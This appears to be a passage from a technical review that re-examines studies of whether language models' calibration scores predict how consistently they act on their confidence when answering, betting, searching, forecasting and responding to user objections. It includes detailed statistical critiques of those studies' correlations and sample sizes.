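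*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, had results closer to RiskEval's. Models whose self-knowledge was better than chance still failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in their weak subjects. Showing them information about their own abilities was not enough to fix this. The failure rate fell by 76% when an external program used each model's scores by subject to decide which questions to pass on.

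In a comparison across 16 models, the same kind of program skipped 48.4% of questions and left no failures in the weak subjects. A program that skipped equally many questions by applying a threshold to the model's confidence in each one left a failure rate of 31.7%. But the comparison favours the first program because it classifies whole subjects as strong or weak, and if it skips every question in a weak subject, no failures can remain there. A fairer comparison would also count mistakes in the strong subjects and the correct answers each program lost by skipping questions.

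### Answering questions that nobody can answer

A model's decision to answer can also change when its information hasn't improved. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked models to forecast events that are close to coin tosses, such as whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days. The model could give a probability, search the web for material dated no later than the question, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal treats declining as correct and calls any decision to answer a "commitment".

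The main test used 40 cases, all dated after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of them. Across 12 models, the commitment rate was 6.5% when the prompt contained only the question, 14.8% when it also gave the current price and an earlier one, and 54.0% when it gave a full panel of technical indicators, the statistics traders compute from past prices and volumes. When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate was only 3.5%, so the models weren't responding to just any table of numbers.

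The figures behind the 54.0% were real. Aggarwal tested fabricated evidence in a separate experiment on 24 combinations of asset and date, again with 12 models:

| What the model saw | Commitment rate |
|---|---|
| Thin panel: price, seven-day change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six indicators taken from an earlier date | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every figure taken from another date | 36.8% |

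The first row includes some market data, though Aggarwal sometimes describes it as having no panel, so its 24.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% for a bare question. The other rows are so similar that, on average, it seems to have made little difference whether the figures were true.

Aggarwal concludes that models commit because the panel looks authoritative, not because of the information it contains. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations. The false figures were consistent with each other, and the model had no way to detect that they were false. A model that relied on every indicator's value, wrongly treating indicators as predictive of prices, would also respond equally to real and false panels. An equally elaborate panel in which every indicator is neutral could isolate the effect of appearance. If models still committed as often, the indicators' values would be very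 unlikely to explain why.

Most of the commitments were also close to 50%. Aggarwal's definition counts an answer of "53%" as a commitment. If only probabilities at least 15 percentage points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The prompt describes answering as a chance to give the client a best probabilistic call and sets no penalty for it, so a forecast near 50% is a defensible reply. It gives the client nearly the same information as declining, though the client may take it more seriously.

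Aggarwal also argues that the models' actions changed while their beliefs did not. The average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points as the evidence grew. But the prompt asks for a probability only if the model chooses to answer. Models answered about 31 times without a panel and more than 250 times with the full one, so the two averages cover different mixtures of models and questions. Asking every model for a probability whether or not it answers would make the comparison fair.

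Despite the study's title, the probabilities were not well calibrated either. With the full panel, their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always answering 50%. The ECE was 0.079 with five groups and 0.211 with ten, so the same answers could look well or badly calibrated depending on the number of groups. When models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time. This may reflect the market more than the models. There were only 40 cases, and the models agreed with each other in 90% of them, mostly by expecting recent price movements to continue. If those movements tended to reverse during the period, the models would all have been wrong together.

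Asking for the judgement first gives better evidence of a gap between judgement and action. When Aggarwal told the models to classify the question as predictable or unpredictable before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. After calling a question unpredictable, they committed only 4 times in 910, counting both the bare questions and those with the full panel. The instruction lowered the overall commitment rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. A general reluctance to answer questions about markets doesn't explain this, because when a panel contained the answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, each of the 12 models answered at least 98.6% of the time and was nearly always right.

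This instruction worked far better than the one in RiskEval, possibly because it made the model reach a verdict before choosing, and the verdict led directly to an action. In RiskEval, the model had to calculate a number and then compare its confidence with that number. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the instructions may not explain the difference.

The models behind these averages also differed widely. In the experiment with fabricated panels, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the thin panel, 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with false indicators. Four other models never committed, but one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, gave mostly unreadable replies, which were counted as non-commitments. Two OpenAI models and Gemma committed nearly every time.

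But a model's behaviour on one set of questions was a poor guide to its behaviour on another. On a second set, about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, Claude Opus 4.8 committed 86.1% of the time with the richest evidence, compared with 12.5% on the real panels in the first experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 45.8% to zero. Declining isn't clearly right for the weather questions, because the panel included a rain forecast that has some predictive value ten days ahead. If a model's commitment rate can change this much with the subject, a static calibration score is unlikely to predict it well.

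Aggarwal also trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. After training, the model did not commit to an answer on any of the 40 stock questions, with or without a panel, but it still answered questions that the data could settle.

The result depended on the format of the reply. When the prompt left no room for reasoning, the model often called the search tool instead of declining, even though no search could reveal the outcome. Across all the trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%. In this format, one version trained on 516 of the cases committed on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather. Automated systems commonly demand short, machine-readable replies, so a test that lets the model reason could give false reassurance.

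### Searching for an answer

Searching gives a model an option besides guessing and abstaining. In the third version of their study, Pal and colleagues first asked each trivia question without a search tool and measured the model's confidence in its answer. One question was which sport, besides football, the fullback Jim Brown excelled in at Syracuse University. They then asked each question again and let the model call the tool instead of answering. In a second turn, the model repeated its answer or search query in machine-readable form.

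To score a model, the researchers sort the 400 TriviaQA questions by confidence, divide them into ten equal groups, and calculate the share of questions in each group that the model answered without searching. The consistency score is Spearman's rank correlation between a group's confidence and that share. It is +1 if the model searches less in every successive group as confidence rises, and −1 if it searches more in every successive group. Some combinations of model and confidence measure scored close to 0, so confidence was almost no help in predicting which questions the model would look up.

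Pal and colleagues use ranks because their prompt doesn't determine how often a model should search. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a search costs k points, and the tool is always right. Searching then earns 1 − k and answering earns c on average, so the model should search when

c < 1 − k

If the penalty for a search is 0.05 points, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 95%. If the penalty is half a point, it should search only when its confidence is below 50%. If there is no penalty, it should search unless it is certain. The prompt includes an instruction to search only if unsure but doesn't specify a penalty, so any of these thresholds could apply. Under all of them, the model should search at least as often on questions where it is less confident.

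A rank correlation depends on the order of the values but not on the size of the differences between them. Suppose a model's questions are sorted into ten groups by confidence, and the share it answers without searching rises by one percentage point per group, from 50% in the least confident group to 59% in the most confident. The correlation is +1, although confidence has almost no influence on the model's decisions. Another model whose share rises in equal steps from 5% to 95% also gets +1.

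Even a model that makes the right decision every time can get less than a perfect score on this measure. Suppose a model searches for every question in the five least confident groups and for none in the other five. Its decisions follow its confidence perfectly, but its Spearman coefficient is 0.87 because of the ties within each half. If its threshold is lower and it searches only in the least confident group, the score is 0.52. A model that always searches gets no score, because a correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities never changes.

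The score is a correlation across only ten points, so chance alone would put it above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty if searching had nothing to do with confidence. Each group has 40 questions, so a true share of 50% will often come out anywhere from 42% to 58%. A score near 0 is also ambiguous without the model's overall search rate, because when a model hardly ever searches, most groups are tied at or near 100% and a few stray searches can determine the ranking.

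### Changing an answer after an objection

In the last of these tests, Pal and colleagues replied to each answer with "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." The questions came from four datasets: 479 short programs whose output the model had to predict, 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, 448 science questions from GPQA, and 1,000 maths problems from GSM-Symbolic. The score is calculated as in the search test, but uses the stick rate, which is the share of answers the model keeps.

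No single stick rate (how often a model keeps its answer after an objection) is correct, because how much an objection should count depends on who makes it. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection divides the odds that an answer is right by six. A model that was 90% confident should drop to 60% (from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 1.5 to 1) and keep its answer. A model that was 70% confident should drop to 28% and change its answer if another now seems more likely. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection would give the model no reason to change its confidence or its answer.

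The simulated user in this test objects to every answer, so the objections carry no information. A model that knew this could reasonably keep all its answers, and would then have no rank correlation. But a model that assumes the user is ordinary should sometimes change its answer, and do so more often when its confidence is low.

The table gives each model's average consistency score over the four datasets, with confidence read from token probabilities, and the average shares of its right and wrong answers that it kept.

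| Model | Consistency score | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 50.8% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | 66.5% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | 60.7% | 27.2% |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 55.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 49.9% | 33.2% |

All the averages are positive, but scores on individual datasets vary widely. Llama scored 0.988 on the maths problems and −0.891 on SimpleQA, where it was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was. The SimpleQA result is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of −0.168 on GPQA, which Pal and colleagues also cite as a negative result, could easily be.

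Llama's result on SimpleQA depends heavily on the measure of confidence. Using repeated sampling instead of the true/false tokens gave a score of 0.636. Llama got only 9% of the questions right, and the true/false tokens may be a poor guide to which of its mostly wrong answers it is more confident in.

Measuring confidence by sampling also biases this test, however. The model's response to an objection is much like one more sample, so an answer that is stable under sampling will probably be stable after an objection too, even if the model has no separate estimate of its own certainty. A positive correlation is therefore weaker evidence of consistency when confidence comes from sampling.

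The consistency score also doesn't measure whether an objection helps the model correct itself. GPT-4o mini has the highest score in the table, but it was only 8 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about half as high, but it was 34 points more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. A user who wants a model to admit mistakes and defend correct answers might prefer Gemini.

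Some of Gemini's advantage comes from only about 19 wrong answers on the 1,000 maths problems, all of which it gave up when challenged. Without the maths problems, its difference is 18 points, about the same as GPT-4o's but still more than twice GPT-4o mini's. A capable model probably reworks a maths problem after an objection and finds its mistake, however confident it was beforehand. But Gemini also gave up about three quarters of its correct answers on SimpleQA, where there is usually nothing to rework.

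The wording of the objection also affects how often a model keeps its answer. In a separate comparison on the three open models, Pal and colleagues tried five objections, ranging from a request to reconsider to a statement that the answer was wrong. Mistral kept 73% of its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure, 51% when the user asked it to reconsider, and 43% when the user said it was wrong. The most effective objections differed between models, with no clear trend from gentle to blunt. Under all five objections, every model kept a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

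### Making models more consistent under challenge

Pal and colleagues tried to improve the three open models' scores by adding instructions to the prompt. One instruction was to "stick to beliefs you are confident in" and be flexible about the others. With sampled confidence, it raised Llama's average score from 0.585 to about 0.75 and Gemma's by 0.22, while Mistral's fell by 0.03. With token probabilities, all three scores rose, but by 0.10 at most.

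Another instruction required the model to state its confidence. When the researchers measured confidence by sampling, this instruction raised all three models' scores by between 0.13 and 0.25. When they measured confidence by token probabilities, Mistral's score rose by 0.24, but Llama's fell by 0.12 and Gemma's by 0.09.

With sampled confidence, nearly all of Gemma's average improvement came from GPQA, where its original score was only 0.116 and each added instruction raised it by more than 0.8. Its scores on the programs and the maths problems were already high and hardly changed. Pal and colleagues note that the improvement with sampling came mainly from questions the models had initially got wrong.

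They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its instructions. They compared the activations when the model kept an answer with those when it changed one, and extracted a direction that separates the two. They then added this direction to the activations while the model generated its reply. On GPQA, steering raised Mistral's score from −0.467 to 0.455 and Llama's from 0.224 to 0.564.

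Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already represent how confidence should guide a change of mind, and that steering can strengthen this link. The evidence is thin, because they report these gains for datasets where the models started with poor scores, and an unusually low score based on ten groups will tend to rise on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. Neither steered score is high enough to rule out chance on its own, although Mistral's improvement is large. The steering direction also separates keeping an answer from changing it, rather than high confidence from low. Steering in a random direction, or repeating the unsteered test, would show how much of the gain is real.

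## Comparing static scores with consistency across models

The models in these tests differed widely in how consistently they updated, bet, searched and responded to objections. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025, third version) tested whether static scores predict these differences by correlating the models' rankings on static scores with their rankings on consistency.

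### The correlations

The table combines the results of the second and third versions. A positive figure means that models with a better static score were more consistent.

| Test | Measure of belief | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Token probabilities | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Betting, linear utility | Token probabilities | −0.46 | 0.54 |
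| Betting, logarithmic utility | Token probabilities | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Betting, linear utility | Stated probability | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Betting, logarithmic utility | Stated probability | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Searching | Token probabilities | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Searching | Stated probability | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| User challenges | Token probabilities | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| User challenges | Repeated sampling | 0.45 | 0.55 |

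The third version's averages, which exclude updating, are 0.17 for calibration and 0.51 for task performance. Pal and colleagues conclude that calibration on static questions is not enough to predict consistency. They add that better-calibrated models are sometimes less consistent than smaller and weaker ones, a claim that a single pair of models can support without any correlation.

The average for calibration is low in large part because the betting test supplies four of the eight figures. Averaging within each test first, and then across the three tests, raises it from 0.17 to 0.26. Including the updating test raises it to 0.44. The average for task performance stays at 0.51 when the three tests count equally, so it is less sensitive to the weighting.

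Task performance was the better predictor in six of the nine rows, and the two static scores disagreed most about betting. With token probabilities and linear utility, consistency had a correlation of −0.46 with calibration and 0.54 with task performance, which for betting is the Brier score. These two figures limit how closely the static scores can agree with each other. If one ranking has correlations a and b with two others, the correlation between those two can be at most

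ab + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

The sum here is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.50. Among these models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only loosely related even to the Brier score on the same questions.

### What seven models can show

Spearman's coefficient compares each model's position in one ranking with its position in the other. If d is the difference between the two positions and there are no ties, the coefficient for seven models is

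1 − Σd² / 56

In a sample of seven models, a single model can change calibration from a perfect predictor of consistency to a poor one. Suppose the two rankings agree perfectly, and then the best-calibrated model drops from first to last for consistency. The other six each move up one place, so Σd² is 36 + 6 = 42 and the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.25.

If calibration had nothing to do with consistency, all 5,040 possible orders of seven models would be equally likely. A correlation of at least 0.79, positive or negative, would then occur slightly less than 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only the correlation between calibration and updating, at 0.96, passes that threshold. A correlation at least as far from zero as −0.46 would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

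For task performance, the 0.96 also reaches the threshold, and the 0.79 for searching barely does. But the table has sixteen correlations besides the two for updating, and one of them would be expected to reach the threshold by chance.

A confidence interval shows how little the −0.46 settles. The standard approximation converts a correlation r to

z = ½ × log [(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With seven models, the standard error is 0.5. The z for −0.46 is −0.50, so the 95% interval runs from −1.48 to 0.48. Converting back gives correlations from −0.90 to 0.45. The result is compatible with good calibration being a strong sign of inconsistent betting, and also with its being a moderately good sign of consistent betting.

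By the same approximation, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level. With seven models, the chance is about 20%. Even 30 would be too few if many were closely related, because models from the same family probably share training data and methods and so provide less information than unrelated models would. Pal and colleagues' seven models come from five families.

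The claim in the study's abstract that calibration is not enough to guarantee consistency is therefore well supported. The main text makes a stronger claim, based on the negative correlations, that better-calibrated models are more likely to act against their confidence. Seven models are too few to establish that tendency or to rule out a useful positive link between calibration and consistency.

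### Pooled results for user challenges

The correlations of 0.16 and 0.24 for user challenges can't come from a single ranking of seven models. With seven models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient moves in steps of 1/28, or about 0.036, because the sum of squared rank differences is always even. The possible values closest to 0.16 are 0.14 and 0.18, and those closest to 0.24 are 0.21 and 0.25. Repeated sampling covered only three models, for which the coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

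Pal and colleagues probably counted each combination of model and dataset separately. They publish the accuracy and consistency score for every combination. Ranking all 28 combinations by both measures gives a correlation of 0.24 for token probabilities, and ranking the twelve with repeated sampling gives 0.55. Both match the published correlations with task performance. The researchers presumably calculated the correlations with calibration the same way.

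Pooling adds data points but no new models, since each model appears four times. Even if all the points were independent, significance would require a correlation of about 0.37 for 28 points and 0.59 for twelve. None of the four results for user challenges reaches the required value.

It also mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. On the maths problems, the models averaged 89% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.84, the highest for any dataset. On SimpleQA, they averaged only 22% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.48. Mixing the two kinds of difference can create a positive correlation even if more accurate models aren't more consistent on any particular set of questions.

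Separating the datasets gives these correlations between accuracy and consistency across the seven models, with confidence from token probabilities:

| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.39 |
| Program outputs | 0.29 |
| GPQA | −0.29 |
| Maths problems | −0.86 |

The within-dataset values average −0.12, compared with the pooled 0.24. Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs the within-dataset comparison, where the static score did not help on average.

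The −0.86 for maths would be statistically significant if it were the only result, but it is the most extreme of four. It may simply reflect how easy the problems were for the best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model and the least consistent, but it got 98% of the problems right, so there was little reason for its confidence to vary much between answers. Sorting its answers into ten groups would then separate them by tiny differences in confidence. The weaker models made more mistakes, so there was more room for their confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

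### Why updating and betting gave such different results

The 0.96 for updating is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but it is partly due to all three scores in that row using the same posterior, the probability of diabetes that the model gave after seeing the remaining measurements. The consistency score compares this posterior with the one Bayes' rule requires, task performance compares it with the diagnosis, and the ECE measures its calibration. Anything that distorts the posterior can therefore worsen all three scores.

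Suppose the posterior that a model's own figures require is p*, the model reports p, and the diagnosis is o. If the model's departures from p* are pure noise, unrelated to the error in p*, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

average of (p − o)² = average of (p* − o)² + average of (p − p*)²

The last term is the study's measure of incoherence. Suppose three hypothetical models have required posteriors with the same Brier score, 0.18. If their incoherence scores are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.25, their reported posteriors have Brier scores of 0.24, 0.33 and 0.43. Task performance and coherence then have a correlation of 1, but only because the same noise enters both.

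The one-token answers could produce the same effect without noise, because a token probability that overstates the model's estimate can add as much to the calibration error as to the distance from Bayes' rule. The 0.96 might therefore mostly measure how far each model's token probabilities overstate its confidence.

The calibration score in this row describes answers from the second turn of a conversation, after new evidence has arrived, so it isn't really a static score either. To test whether a static benchmark predicts updating, a researcher would take the calibration score from separate questions with no follow-up, and preferably measure confidence in another way.

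For betting, Pal and colleagues did take the calibration score from separate questions, the 127 resolved ones, which opened before 2024 and closed after the start of 2025. They chose these to have a similar spread of market odds to the betting questions, but required only ten forecasters for each instead of 100. The two scores therefore don't share the same answers, but the calibration score is noisy.

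A forecaster with perfect calibration would still get an ECE of about 0.09 on 127 questions if its forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. This happens because the share of events that occur in a group of thirteen questions rarely equals the average forecast. Small differences in ECE between models may therefore be due to chance, although some of that chance affects all the models alike because they answered the same questions.

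Noise in either score usually weakens the measured correlation. If 40% of the variation between models in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would come out at about 0.3 on average. Some of the difference between the correlation of 0.96 for updating and those near zero for betting may therefore come from how the researchers measured calibration, because shared answers could raise the first and noise could pull the others towards zero.

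Noise doesn't favour negative values, though, and overstated confidence should have pushed the logarithmic betting results towards a positive correlation. At a price of 0.454, the best stake is $26.7 for a belief of 0.60 and $98 for a belief of 0.99. A model that stakes $20 on Yes is about $7 from the best stake in the first case and $78 in the second. An overconfident reading of its belief would thus make a cautious bettor look both badly calibrated and inconsistent, which would link calibration positively with consistency. The correlation with token probabilities was still −0.25, so either something else outweighed this effect or the negative value is due to chance.

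The correlation with calibration also changed sign with the measure of belief. With linear utility, it was −0.46 for token probabilities and 0.25 for stated probabilities. The betting prompt doesn't depend on the measure of belief, so the difference must come from the measured beliefs rather than from how the models bet.

### Comparing ways of measuring belief

Pal and colleagues also averaged over models and tests to compare the methods themselves:

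| Measure of belief | Average ECE (lower is better) | Average consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated probability | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Token probabilities were by far the worst calibrated but were more consistent than stated probabilities. Stated probabilities and sampling were about equally well calibrated but differed greatly in consistency. Pal and colleagues conclude that choosing the method with the lowest ECE does not necessarily give confidence estimates that match a model's behaviour better.

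The three averages, however, come from different tests. The average for stated probabilities covers betting and searching, the one for sampling covers only user challenges, and the one for token probabilities covers all three. The 0.614 for sampling is the average of the three open models' scores for user challenges, which were 0.585, 0.573 and 0.684. Token probabilities averaged 0.407 on the same models and test, so sampling still leads, although the challenge test itself favours sampled confidence.

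Sampling and stated probabilities can't be compared in this way, because no test used both. To include betting in the averages, Pal and colleagues converted the distance from the best bet, which runs from $0 to $200, to a scale from +1 to −1. On that scale, a model that refuses to bet when the best stake is $26.7 scores 0.73, only because the best stake is small. In the search test, a score of 0.73 requires a fairly steady relationship between confidence and searching. The averages combine the two kinds of score as if they meant the same thing.

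### How better calibration can lower consistency

A negative link between calibration and consistency can arise without any change in what a model does. Take a model that answers every question in the exam with negative marking, always reports 95% confidence, and is right 30% of the time. At a penalty of 10, it should answer whenever its confidence is at least 90.9%, so all its decisions match its reported confidence. Now suppose a developer recalibrates the reports, so that the model gives 30% for every answer but still answers everything:

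| Reported confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Average score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | −6.7 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.609 | −6.7 |

The calibration error has disappeared, and consistency has fallen from perfect to zero. The model still gives the same answers and loses the same number of points. If anything, the developer has made progress, because a program could now apply the threshold to the calibrated 30%, abstain on every question and score 0.

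This works because the model always answers, whatever its confidence. Its policy consistency is the share of questions on which its reported confidence reaches the threshold, so overconfidence raises it. The effect also depends on the size of the penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is only 9.1%, so answering is consistent with either report.

Comparing models has the same weakness when they behave alike but report different levels of confidence. For example, the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in RiskEval almost never abstained. Wang and colleagues don't report correlations across models, but they publish each model's ECE and policy consistency. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 and above, ranking the ten models by both measures gives a correlation of −0.25 between good calibration and consistency. The same calculation gives −0.25 on GPQA Diamond and 0.04 on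 GSM8K. With ten models, significance requires about 0.65, so none of these correlations is evidence of a link. The 95% interval for −0.25 runs from about −0.76 to 0.45.

Averaging over all the penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, including the low ones, gives −0.59, which still falls short of significance.

Normalised regret gives a much stronger correlation of −0.78, meaning that better-calibrated models tended to give up more expected points. This is statistically significant, but it has the same cause as the invented example. When a model answers but shouldn't, its regret is how far its stated confidence falls below the threshold, so higher confidence means lower regret. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between stated confidence and low regret is 0.97. Higher stated confidence also tends to mean worse calibration on an exam where most answers are wrong.

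The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best ECE of the ten models, at 0.474, but the worst policy consistency, at 0.119. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had an ECE of 0.816, but its policy consistency was 0.492 and its regret was the lowest of all. Its stated confidence averaged 93.5%, compared with 76.1% for DeepSeek. Despite its lower consistency, DeepSeek lost fewer points, with a normalised utility of −0.610 compared with −0.790 for Qwen3-Next.

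Across the ten models, good calibration correlated with normalised utility (0.87), but this is little evidence that calibration predicts better decisions. When models answer nearly everything, their utility depends almost entirely on their accuracy. Accuracy also strongly affects the ECE of models that are very confident and mostly wrong. The more accurate models therefore did better on both measures without making better decisions about when to answer.

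Recalibration can affect betting in a similar way. If it moves a model's reading from 0.60 to 0.40 when the price is 0.454, the best side switches from Yes to No. An unchanged bet on Yes then becomes inconsistent, while an unchanged bet on No becomes consistent. Better calibration could therefore raise or lower consistency, depending on which mistakes it corrected.

This affects the search and challenge tests less because they use only the order of a model's confidence levels. Halving every probability would change the ECE but not that order. But this is another reason to expect weak correlations, because a correction that preserves the order can improve a model's calibration by any amount without changing its consistency score. A measure of belief fitted to a model's actions, such as the hidden variable in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also depends less on the scale of a single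 reported number.

### Coherent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Researchers have found stronger correlations between the accuracy of a model's forecasts and their consistency with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) sought a way to evaluate forecasts about distant events without waiting for the outcomes. They reasoned that if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate, a check for contradictions could serve as an early measure of accuracy.

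They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known answers. From each set they built groups of related questions to check whether forecasts followed ten rules of probability. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

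One of their two measures of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the profit is

−2 × log [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

This is zero when a + b = 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.010, and for 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057. Both totals are 0.10 away from 1, but the second pair scores higher because a difference of ten percentage points matters more near 0 or 1. The other measure, which Paleka and colleagues call frequentist, compares a contradiction with the random error of a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often the event happens.

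The table gives the correlation between the Brier score and two measures of inconsistency, guaranteed profit and the frequentist measure, in that order. Lower is better on all three, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
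| "A and B" within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Rewording: same probability for the same question | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| "A or B" within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The models' error rates on the college questions in MMLU, a static benchmark, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second. Taken together, the consistency checks predicted forecasting accuracy better than these error rates did.

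The conditional check probably does better than the negation check because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always replies 0.5 passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly. It fails the conditional check because its answers for "A" and "B given A" imply 0.25 for "A and B", but it gives 0.5. Pal and colleagues' updating test also depends on conditional probabilities, and it produced the strongest correlation in their study. The agreement between the two studies is suggestive, but the 0.96 correlation has the shared-answer problem, and some of Paleka and colleagues' correlations may have a milder form of it. Their groups of questions start from the same sets that supply the Brier scores, so a noisy forecast can count against a model on both measures.

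Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency. They excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always giving 50%, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

These results concern contradictions between forecasts and involve no actions. They also use the Brier score rather than the ECE. In three of the four rows of results from Pal and colleagues' betting tests, the Brier score was also more closely related to consistency than the ECE was. A static score that includes discrimination, as the Brier score does, may predict consistency better than calibration alone, but no study has compared the two on enough models to say.

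There may also be less variation in consistency left to predict. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested handled mutually exclusive and nested markets reliably, and a check that nearly all models pass is little use for ranking them. But earlier and later work found plenty of contradictions when each question was asked separately. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, more than half of o1-mini's pairs of answers to a question and its negation were at least as inconsistent as giving one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6.

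### Changing one property to see whether the other follows

A correlation across models doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that takes GPT-4o mini's forecasts on related questions and replaces them with the nearest ones a trader couldn't exploit. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Consistency checks could therefore lose their value as a measure of accuracy if developers trained models to pass them.

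Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated this kind of experiment with a newer forecaster. They gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, along with related questions written by another model. Because they used a single forecaster, their study can't confirm the correlation across models, but it shows what happened when they changed that forecaster's probabilities in different ways:

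| Change to the forecasts | Brier score | Violations by sets of outcomes that should sum to 1 | Violations by nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +27.8% | +5.3% |
| Another model reconciles them, without training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Replacement by the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues' trained model | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |

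A negative value means an improvement in every column. One event is nested in another if it can happen only if the other does. For example, winning an election by at least five points is nested in winning by at least one.

Platt scaling is a standard way to improve calibration. It fits a formula to past forecasts and outcomes, then applies the formula to each new probability separately:

log-odds after = a × (log-odds before) + b

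This can make a consistent set of forecasts inconsistent. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the formula multiplies the log-odds by 1.5 and adds nothing. The new probabilities are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.04, which sum to 0.90. With two candidates, the same formula would have kept the total at 1.

The experiment shows that a method developers use to improve calibration can make related forecasts contradict each other more. It isn't clear evidence that better calibration causes worse consistency, because the Brier score also got slightly worse. The correction that Yuan and colleagues fitted to earlier questions evidently didn't suit the later ones.

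By contrast, the untrained model that reconciled the forecasts removed every violation but made them less accurate. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set also removed every violation, but slightly improved accuracy. The effect of consistency on accuracy therefore depended on how Yuan and colleagues made the forecasts consistent.

Their own method did well on both, partly because they trained a model to reduce the Brier score and the violations together. The model was also given the reasoning behind each original forecast, including evidence from web searches. Without that reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the extra evidence rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

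## Judging whether the mismatch lies in the model or in the measurement

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between models' beliefs and their actions, and suspect that both are partly right. A model may have a belief and act on it, but the number researchers elicit may be a poor measure of that belief. Or the model may have no fixed belief and arrive at a different estimate depending on how and when someone asks. A static calibration score describes only the elicited number, so if a model acts on something else, there is no particular reason for the score to predict its actions.

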